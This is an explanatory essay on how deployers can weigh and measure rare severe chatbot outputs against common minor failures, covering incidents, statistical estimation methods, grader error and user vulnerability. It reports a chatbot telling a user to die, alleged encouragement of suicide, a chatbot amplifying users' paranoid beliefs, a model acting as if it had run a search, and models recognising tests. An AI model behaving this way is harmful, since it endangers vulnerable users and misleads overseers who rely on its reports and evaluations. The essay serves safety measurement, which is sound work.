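# Weighing Severity Against Frequency for Rare Harmful Chatbot Outputs to Vulnerable Users

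## The choice between rare severe outputs and common minor failures

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and compose each reply piece by piece with some randomness, so nobody can list in advance everything they will write. Most failures are small, such as a wrong date, a pointless refusal or a clumsy remark. Very rarely, a chatbot produces a reply that could contribute to a death, for instance by telling a distressed person to die. This happens with general chatbots and may happen with companion apps, which are chatbots designed for an ongoing personal, friendly or romantic relationship with the user. The company that offers the product (the *deployer*, whether or not it trained the model) can make such replies rarer, but doing so usually takes money, causes delay or makes millions of ordinary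 conversations worse. Regulators, doctors and courts have long had to decide what sacrifices are justified to prevent such rare harms from other products.

A *severe output* is a response, or a series of responses in one conversation, that could contribute to death or serious injury. A *minor failure* is a wrong, unhelpful or mildly upsetting response, or a needless refusal, whose effects are small and reversible.

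### The Gemini exchange of November 2024

On 13 November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for an assignment on the difficulties of ageing adults. The first nineteen prompts went normally, according to Hackread's *Google's Gemini AI Chatbot Keeps Telling Users to Die*. The twentieth included a true-or-false question about the number of American households led by grandparents, as Carroll reported in *Google's AI chatbot Gemini tells user to 'please die'* (2024). Gemini's reply ignored the question. It addressed Reddy as "human", told him "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed", called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended with "Please die. Please."

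In *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day. His sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him at the time, worried that the same words might lead someone who was alone and already considering self-harm to act on those thoughts.

Google told CBS News that the reply was one of the "non-sensical responses" that large language models sometimes produce, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. It told the Australian technology outlet Information Age that the reply was "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation", and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the chat. Google also could not rule out that somebody had deliberately provoked the reply, according to FOX Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'*, though Reddy denies doing so.

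These explanations imply different risks. If language models in general occasionally produce such text, it could appear in any conversation, and with enough conversations there will be more messages like the one Reddy received. If the cause lay in this one chat, closing it removes most of the danger. Results from people who reopened the shared chat point towards the chat itself. PPC Land reported that when one of them answered "But I don't want to", Gemini drafted a reply saying that "it would be best for everyone if you did". Another found that such replies came "pretty often" if the prompt ended with a stray space. So something in the text of this conversation probably made the reply likely. But readers of the log also noticed that Reddy's last prompt contained leftover quiz formatting and blank lines, which students often paste into chatbots. If these triggered the reply, many conversations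 that nobody ever shared could contain the same trigger.

Neither PPC Land nor Hackread identifies anyone who received a similar message after expressing suicidal thoughts, although stories of such a case circulated within days. The replies they trace came from curious people continuing Reddy's chat. The nearest case is an allegation in a March 2026 lawsuit, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026), that Gemini instructed a user named Jonathan Gavalas to kill himself and reassured him when he said he was terrified of dying. That allegation concerns a long involvement with the chatbot, not an unexpected message during homework.

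The comparison that matters doesn't require a confirmed case. If Reddy's exact message had reached the reader his sister had in mind, any log would still have recorded one failure, as it did for him, but the chance of a death would have been far higher.

### Why a failure rate cannot rank failures

A *failure rate* is the share of conversations in which a given kind of failure occurs. Each failure counts once regardless of severity, so a misspelt name counts as much as an instruction to die.

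Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, a review of 200 studies, describe a tension between failures that are severe but rare, such as one piece of fatal medical advice, and failures that are minor but common, such as students using a chatbot to do their homework. They want both tallies of known incidents and error rates across all users, but their review did not quantify how often the harms occur. *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, covers a death linked to Gemini and millions of incorrect search answers an hour in the same AI-generated summary. A reader can't tell from either figure which problem Google should work on first.

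Ranking them takes two more quantities. The *chance of harm given the output* is the probability that a severe output, once received, leads to a death or injury that would not otherwise have happened. The *harm weight* is a number that states how bad one kind of harm is relative to another. *Expected harm* multiplies these by the number of events and adds up the results over all kinds of failure:

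$$H = \sum_i N_i \times p_i \times w_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of failures of kind $i$ in some period, $p_i$ is the chance that one of them causes its harm, and $w_i$ is the weight of that harm.

An invented chatbot, the *example product*, illustrates the arithmetic. It has 50 million users, who hold 100 million conversations a week. Minor failures occur in 2% of conversations and severe outputs in 1 in 10 million. At any time, 0.15% of its users are at risk, and 0.15% of its conversations are *at-risk conversations*, in which the user is suicidal, psychotic, manic or otherwise in acute distress, whether or not the user says so.

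Each week the example product therefore produces 2,000,000 minor failures and 10 severe outputs. The severe outputs account for more of the expected harm only if each one counts for more than 200,000 minor failures.

That 200,000 is the product of two numbers, the probability $p$ that a severe output causes its harm and the weight $w$ of that harm. If every minor failure causes a harm of weight 1, $p \times w$ must reach 200,000 for the totals to match. If one severe output in 100 leads to a death, a death must then weigh as much as 20 million minor failures. If only one in 10,000 does, a death must weigh as much as 2 billion. Two people who agree on how bad a death is could therefore differ a hundredfold in the weight they give a severe output, because they disagree about how often one leads to a death.

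Much of that disagreement depends on who receives the reply. Suppose the ten weekly severe outputs occur in random conversations, as a glitch would. Then 0.15% of them reach at-risk conversations, which is 0.015 a week, or about one every 67 weeks. Suppose instead that severe outputs occur only in at-risk conversations, because a despairing user steers the exchange towards death and the model follows. Then all ten reach people in danger, some 520 a year. The failure rate is 1 in 10 million in both cases, but the number of endangered recipients differs by a factor of almost 670. Reddy's case looks like the random kind, while the Gavalas lawsuit alleges something closer to the second.

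Deployers can't eliminate either kind of failure outright, so they have to choose among safeguards, each of which trades one kind for the other at a different rate. Comparing the total harm from each kind doesn't settle that choice. Suppose a safeguard halves severe outputs, from ten a week to five, but makes the model slightly more cautious, so that minor failures rise from 2% to 2.1% of conversations. That adds 100,000 minor failures a week, or 20,000 for each severe output prevented. A deployer that counts one severe output as equal to 50,000 minor failures should install the safeguard, even though, by the same weighting, minor failures already do four times as much total harm as severe outputs.

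This reasoning assumes that a large enough reduction in other harms can outweigh any harm. Some people would reject that trade and set a *risk ceiling*, a maximum rate for one class of harm that applies regardless of gains elsewhere. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility of a ceiling of zero for grave failures in critical applications, even if that means not using language models there until someone has proved them safe.

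### How many users are at risk

The example product's share of at-risk users matches an estimate for a real product, ChatGPT. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

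OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially and that later ones might not be comparable. This caution is justified, because when something is this uncommon, small differences in how one defines or detects it change the result a great deal. The company's detection system also has to trade precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) against recall (the share of unsafe conversations it flags), so catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some wrong flags.

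The 0.15% is a share of people and the 0.05% is a share of messages, and only the message figure includes implicit signs, so neither can be converted into the other. OpenAI gave no share of conversations, so the example product uses the user figure instead. A weekly share also doesn't show how many different people go through such a crisis in a year. The estimates describe what users wrote and don't measure how often ChatGPT answered badly.

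For a long time there was nothing to compare them with. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. No newer estimate has clearly replaced the 2025 one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls the dangerous cases "much rarer" than safe ones but gives no percentage. When OpenAI launched a feature that can alert a user's friend, Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* still used the older figure of more than a million people a week.

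The number of users has grown since Platformer calculated what the shares meant at 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the count above 900 million in February 2026, and the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion that September.

| Weekly users | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
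|---|---|---|
| 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 900 million (February 2026) | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The lower two rows depend on the shares having stayed the same while the model and its users changed, which is doubtful. At this scale, an error of 0.05 percentage points would raise or lower the count by 600,000 people.

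### What a deployer can do

A deployer that finds a severe output can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who may use the product, accept the risk, or withdraw the model. In practice, companies combine several of these.

Retraining reduces the number of severe outputs a model produces. After its October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less frequent in real use, but it did not publish the starting rate. On more than 1,000 test conversations chosen for their difficulty, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI says these error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the remaining 9% cannot be applied to the millions of people in the table. If severe outputs in the example product fell by 65%, ten a week would become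 three or four. However, a reply can fall short of a clinical ideal without endangering anyone, and severe failures may not fall at the same rate as mild ones. The clinicians who graded the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

Filtering leaves the model unchanged and instead blocks a reply or passes the conversation to a more cautious model. OpenAI does the latter with some sensitive conversations. In May 2026 it also described short "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, and reported that they improved performance by 39% on suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. Users in its tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do little to worsen ordinary chats, although the evidence comes from OpenAI's own testing. The persistent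 problem with filters is the *false alarm*, a conversation that a safeguard treats as at-risk when it is not. Because real cases are so rare, even an accurate filter can raise more false alarms than true ones.

Restricting users is meant to reduce the chance of harm by keeping the product away from the people a bad reply would hurt most. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a separate version with stronger protections. The company automatically places users in this version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its system judges them to be under 18. A company can estimate age, but age is a rough stand-in for *vulnerability at the time of use*, the state or situation during a conversation that makes harm from a given output more likely or more severe. Age checks don't identify adults who are vulnerable because of a personal crisis.

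Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age after the Gemini incident that nobody can predict with complete accuracy how such software will react in every situation. Any deployer that keeps its chatbot running therefore accepts some rate of severe outputs, whether or not it has specified that rate. Safety regulators call a risk *tolerable* if people accept it in return for benefits and the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

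Withdrawing the model eliminates its severe outputs. For the example product, it also eliminates about 98 million conversations a week in which nothing went wrong, or 9.8 million for each severe output prevented. Some of these are among the 150,000 weekly at-risk conversations, where a good reply might have directed someone to help. The expected-harm formula omits that loss unless the deployer adds a term for it.

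## Measuring how often a rare output occurs

The example product has an assumed severe-output rate of 1 in 10 million. A real deployer has to estimate this rate, preferably before release and from far fewer conversations than users will later hold. If the deployer simply runs test conversations and counts the severe outputs, the count will almost always be zero because these outputs are so rare.

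### What a clean test establishes

Suppose every conversation has the same probability $p$ of a severe output and no conversation affects another. The chance that $n$ tests all come out clean is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

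The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Any rate above $3/n$ would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so a tester who saw none can take $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They give the rule for samples larger than 30.

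If the example product's deployer tests 3,000 realistic at-risk conversations and finds no severe outputs, the upper bound on their rate is 1 in 1,000, which still allows 150 severe outputs among the 150,000 such conversations each week. Showing that the rate over all conversations is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million tests with no severe outputs. A product whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10 million would produce three severe outputs on average in that many tests and would produce none only 5% of the time, so a product needs a true rate well below the limit to pass reliably.

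Far fewer tests are needed if the deployer knows where the failures are. If all ten weekly severe outputs occur in at-risk conversations, the rate there is 1 in 15,000, and 45,000 clean tests of such conversations are enough to rule out a higher one. If the failures are random glitches, concentrating on at-risk conversations does not reduce the number of tests needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes an automated version of this approach, in which an algorithm learns which inputs tend to fail and tests those more heavily. It estimated error rates with a relative standard error of about 1%, but those rates were between 0.1% and 0.01%, at least a thousand times higher than 1 in 10 million.

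The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators have companies apply the rule to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, 3,000 clean tests don't rule out 150 severe outputs a week, but they give no reason to expect that many.

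Finally, the tests must be independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials in which children received the varnish repeatedly and none had a related adverse event. A child who tolerates the first application will probably tolerate the second, so the researchers calculated bounds for three levels of correlation between applications to the same child: none, 0.5 and complete. Chatbot tests have the same problem when a tester collects several answers to each prompt. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts make 3,000 tests, but with complete correlation they count as only 300, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. With a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction makes them count as about 545, and the bound would allow about 825 severe outputs a week.

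### One answer per prompt

Sampling only one answer per prompt avoids this correlation but doesn't show how much the answers to a prompt vary. Replies are partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may later get a harmful one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five models whose weights anyone can download. The requests were direct, such as how to write a deceptive email to get people's banking details, and used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. The researchers first collected a single answer to each request, generated by always taking the most likely next piece of text. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had an automated judge mark the harmful ones.

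| Model | Requests that got a harmful answer: single answer | Requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that failed at least once, not the share of answers that failed. A request that failed once in 10,000 answers counts as much as one that failed half the time. But drawing only one answer per request can't show whether the model always handles a request safely or does so 99.9% of the time. Drawing too few answers can also rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had drawn about 1,000 answers per request.

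How much repeated sampling matters depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) put 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A deployer can therefore estimate its weekly total of unsafe answers by asking many different prompts a few times each, but it has to repeat each prompt many times to learn which ones are dangerous and whether distressed people write such prompts.

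Not every prompt needs to be asked equally often. Broadwater and Broadwater used the first five answers and the wording of the prompts to predict which apparently safe prompts had hidden failures. The 10% of prompts they ranked as most suspicious accounted for 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B.

### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers per prompt are expensive, and still far too few for a probability of 1 in 10 million. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing answers from a different model that fails more often, and then correcting for the difference. Researchers usually obtain this second model by altering the original so that it produces the failure more readily. The estimate for one prompt is

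$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are answers from the altered model, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write that answer, $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the altered model would, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

For example, suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in a million answers, and the altered model writes it once in a hundred. The altered model produces the reply 10,000 times as often, so each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. A thousand answers from the altered model will contain about ten such replies, which add up to 0.001 failures, for an estimated rate of 1 in a million answers. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10 million answers to produce the reply ten times.

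Angell and colleagues matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. That September, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, in the tests that were easiest to verify, its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation needed to train the second model. However, the study used small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and chose test events whose true probability could be established independently, such as the appearance of particular pieces of text. On the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. With an error of that size,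 if the example product's true rate were ten severe outputs a week, the estimate could be anything from less than one to 160.

The more serious danger is that the altered model fails in different ways from the original. For example, the altered chatbot might readily insult users, while the original's rare failure is to gently agree that a user's death would be a relief. No practical number of sampled insults would reveal that failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the altered model has to cover every region where the original fails, and that building such a model generally requires the information the test is supposed to provide.

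In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz found large errors in importance sampling when they studied insecure computer code. On one task, it gave about one seventy-fifth of the failure rate they counted directly. On another, one version of the method overestimated the rate elevenfold because a single unusual failure dominated the result. Their alternative is to alter the model so that failures are common, measure how steeply the failure rate falls as the model is brought back towards the original, and extrapolate to the original's rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The worst underestimate was about eight times too low, and all the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

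Even an exact figure for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning or adding tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. People in distress also express the same thought in many ways, so a deployer needs to know how the probability varies across prompts, and especially how high it gets.

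### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict those highest values from a small test. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question its *elicitation probability*, and distinguish two kinds of risk over $n$ prompts. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one prompt produces the behaviour when each gets a single answer:

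$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ enormously. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is only 1 in 100,000, but the aggregate risk is 63%. A deployer that looked only for a single high-risk prompt would find none and could still expect a failure.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases linearly as the score rises, a pattern known as a Gumbel tail. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

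Suppose, for example, that 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and 1 in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. This tenfold step in rarity reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the next tenfold step reduces it by another third, to about 2.7, and the one after that to about 1.8. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore fail about once in 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Yet a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

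Jones and colleagues tested their method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast risk in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across these settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates of the same size.

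Most of these experiments measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They could reliably predict the worst-case risk in 70% of their 7,725 reworded requests from the other 30%.

Schwarzer and Niekum examined why the forecast errs. In ordinary cases it is biased toward overestimating, which is safer than underestimating. But the forecast can be too low if a rare group of prompts fails much more often than the rest and the test set contains none of them, because the line then doesn't reflect that group.

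At-risk conversations could easily be such a group. They make up 0.15% of the example product's traffic, so a random sample of 900 conversations has about a 26% chance of containing none, while a sample of 90,000 would contain about 135. A deployer can avoid this by sampling at-risk conversations separately, but this only works for groups it already knows about. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour.

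### Models reachable only through an interface

Many deployers rent a model from another company and can only send it prompts and read its replies, so they can't use most of these methods. Importance sampling and the extrapolation by Reichherzer and colleagues both need the probability of every piece of an answer under two models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. But it identifies those answers using the model's internal representations, which an outside customer can't see either.

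In September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues published a method that needs only prompts and replies (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). They tested it on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure they measured was an excessively long reply, which wastes computing power. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments in which models write.

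The method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest replies, and varies those prompts to build a new set whose replies are all at least that long, then repeats the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final set exceeded the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of exceeding the target is therefore $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335$, or roughly 1 in 3,000. This estimate required 3,700 replies, while direct sampling would need about 30,000 to find ten examples. GPT-5.4, on its highest setting, exceeded the target for about 1.3% of prompts.

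A deployer worried about severe outputs can't use these numbers or this procedure as they are. A formula assembles the prompts from the vocabulary of a different, smaller model, and they don't represent what users write. Swapping that smaller model for another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading any of them as rates in real use. Length also increases gradually, which gives the method a measure of how close it is to the target output. Applying the method to encouragement of suicide would require a score that rises steadily from a slightly cold reply to a lethal one, and it is unclear whether a model's failures progress that way. For outputs that occur about once in 10 million responses, a customer with only interface access still has to rely on direct sampling and the rule of three, or on its supplier's own tests.

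### Test prompts and real conversations

Many tests contain unusually difficult prompts, as OpenAI's self-harm tests do, and are also easy for a model to recognise. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate how safe it is in real use.

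One way to estimate how often a new model will give bad replies is to test it on real conversations. Researchers take conversations that users held with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that are bad is the forecast rate for the new model. One study using this method analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models.

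Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, a 21-fold error. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, which engineers may be able to remove. Only 11 of the 20 categories had forecasts more accurate than simply assuming the rate would not change, although the method did better where rates had changed substantially.

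Outsiders can try the same approach on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but the estimates are still useful to a customer or regulator without access to the company's records.

Neither version reliably detects very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The study also left out temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people in a crisis choose those options more often than others, the sample contains too few of them.

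Rare outputs are even harder to measure in long conversations. Williams and colleagues test only the new model's next reply, so the older model has written all the earlier ones. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts covered general categories of misbehaviour. A severe output can also be a series of responses, as the Gavalas lawsuit alleges. A new model that gradually starts agreeing with a suicidal user might look safe if each test begins from a conversation that the older model handled better.

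Angell and colleagues described how importance sampling could be extended to whole conversations but did not test this. The method would need a simulated user who reacts as a despairing person would. The correction ratios for successive replies also multiply, so a ratio of two per reply grows to about a million after twenty replies, and a handful of conversations can then determine the estimate. For now, only monitoring after release shows how real users and a new model influence each other over many turns.

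### When the grader errs more often than the model

Nobody can read 30 million test replies, so testers have another language model grade them. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of severe outputs, $r$ the share of them that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate is then

$$r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

A grader might catch 90% of severe outputs and wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless replies. If it checked one reply from each of the example product's 100 million weekly conversations, it would catch nine of the ten severe outputs and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless replies. The measured rate would be 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that wrong flags matter far more than missed cases when the thing measured is rare.

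In principle, a deployer can correct for wrong flags by calculating $\theta$ as the flagged rate minus $f$, divided by $r - f$, but this requires knowing $f$ almost perfectly. If the true value is 0.1001% and the deployer believes it is 0.1%, the corrected estimate includes about 110 severe outputs a week that never happened. Estimating $f$ to within one part in a million would require checking around a billion replies by hand.

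*Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a matching adjustment for testing whether a product meets a limit. With this grader, a product exactly at a limit of 1 severe output in 10 million would get 100,009 flags a week, while a product with no severe outputs would get 100,000. Chance alone moves the weekly count by about 300.

Graders that miss failures cause the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined automated judges of chatbots that carry out transactions for customers, and found that they caught only about 18 to 22% of defects. If a grader catches a fifth of severe outputs, 3,000 clean tests provide as much evidence as 600 with a grader that misses none. The bound for at-risk conversations rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, or from 150 severe outputs a week to 750. This calculation requires people to have checked how many real failures the grader misses. *Catching One in Five*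 concludes that without such a check, a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

Grading fewer, better-chosen conversations helps more than any correction. If the example product's deployer can identify its 150,000 weekly at-risk conversations and all ten severe outputs occur there, the same grader produces about 150 wrong flags and nine correct ones. A small team can read 159 replies a week, and many of the wrong flags will probably be borderline cases worth reading anyway. If the severe outputs instead occur at random across all conversations, so few will be in the at-risk group that the team would read about 10,000 wrong flags for each severe output it found.

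## Vulnerability at the time of use

Whether severe outputs cluster in at-risk conversations affects how many people they hurt, as well as how easily a deployer can find them.

### Traits and states

Vulnerability can come from lasting traits, such as youth, a psychiatric diagnosis or social isolation, or from passing states, such as a suicidal crisis, a manic episode or intoxication. A trait can make a state more likely, but it poorly predicts whether someone is in that state now. Most people with bipolar disorder are not manic on a given day, and people with no diagnosis can become suicidal.

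Suppose 10% of the example product's users share a trait that makes an at-risk conversation five times as likely. This group would then account for about 36% of at-risk conversations. A deployer that restricted only this group's conversations would miss the other 64%, and more than 99% of the conversations it restricted would not be at-risk.

A deployer that records a user's traits once still has to keep reassessing the user's state, which may change during a conversation. For example, alcohol may take effect, or a partner may end the relationship by text. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* that people often move from suicidal thoughts to an attempt too quickly for anyone to intervene.

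The chatbot's replies can also change the user's state. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of conversations in which users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude suspected that someone was watching or following them. Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and over 30 to 50 or more exchanges the suspicions grew into elaborate conspiracies. The conversations probably helped make these users more vulnerable than they were at the start.

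Even if a user's state stays the same, the evidence for it may be many messages back. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, who explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of suicidal danger. Later the user wrote only in the code. A separate program that scanned the user's messages did not react, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis contacts.

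### Two effects on expected harm

Vulnerability makes a harmful reply more likely to cause harm, since a suicidal reader is more likely than a calm one to act on encouragement to die. It can also raise the failure rate, because people in distress write messages that models handle badly. The users most likely to be harmed by a bad reply can therefore also be more likely to receive one.

Let $q$ be the share of conversations that are at-risk, and let $k$ be the failure rate in those conversations divided by the failure rate elsewhere. The share of all severe outputs that reach at-risk conversations is then

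$$s = \frac{qk}{qk + (1-q)}$$

For the example product, $q$ is 0.0015. In the table, the total stays at ten severe outputs a week and only $k$ varies. The death estimates use invented rates of one death per 100 severe outputs in at-risk conversations and one per 100,000 elsewhere.

| Failure rate in at-risk conversations, relative to others | Severe outputs reaching at-risk conversations, per week | Deaths per year |
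|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 10 times | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 100 times | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 times | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 times | 9.4 | 4.9 |

If the failure rate is a thousand times higher in at-risk conversations than elsewhere, it is about 1 in 25,000 in those conversations and 1 in 25 million in the rest. Six of the ten severe outputs then reach people in danger, 400 times as many as if the outputs were spread randomly across all conversations. Expected deaths rise about 240-fold, although the overall failure rate is still 1 in 10 million.

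A deployer that works only with averages can't see this difference. Over all conversations, the average chance that a severe output would cause a death is about 1 in 40,000. Multiplying that by 520 severe outputs a year gives 0.013 deaths, whichever row of the table is true. The calculation is right only for the first row, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. If $f$ is the failure rate in a given conversation and $p$ the chance of harm there, then

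$$E[fp] = E[f]\,E[p] + \mathrm{Cov}(f,p)$$

where $E$ stands for the average over conversations and $\mathrm{Cov}$ for the covariance, which is positive when failures are more common where they do more damage. In the thousandfold case, the covariance accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths.

Averages can also make a worse model look better. Suppose an update cuts severe outputs in ordinary conversations from four a week to one but raises them in at-risk conversations from six to eight. The overall failure rate falls by a tenth, but expected deaths rise by a third.

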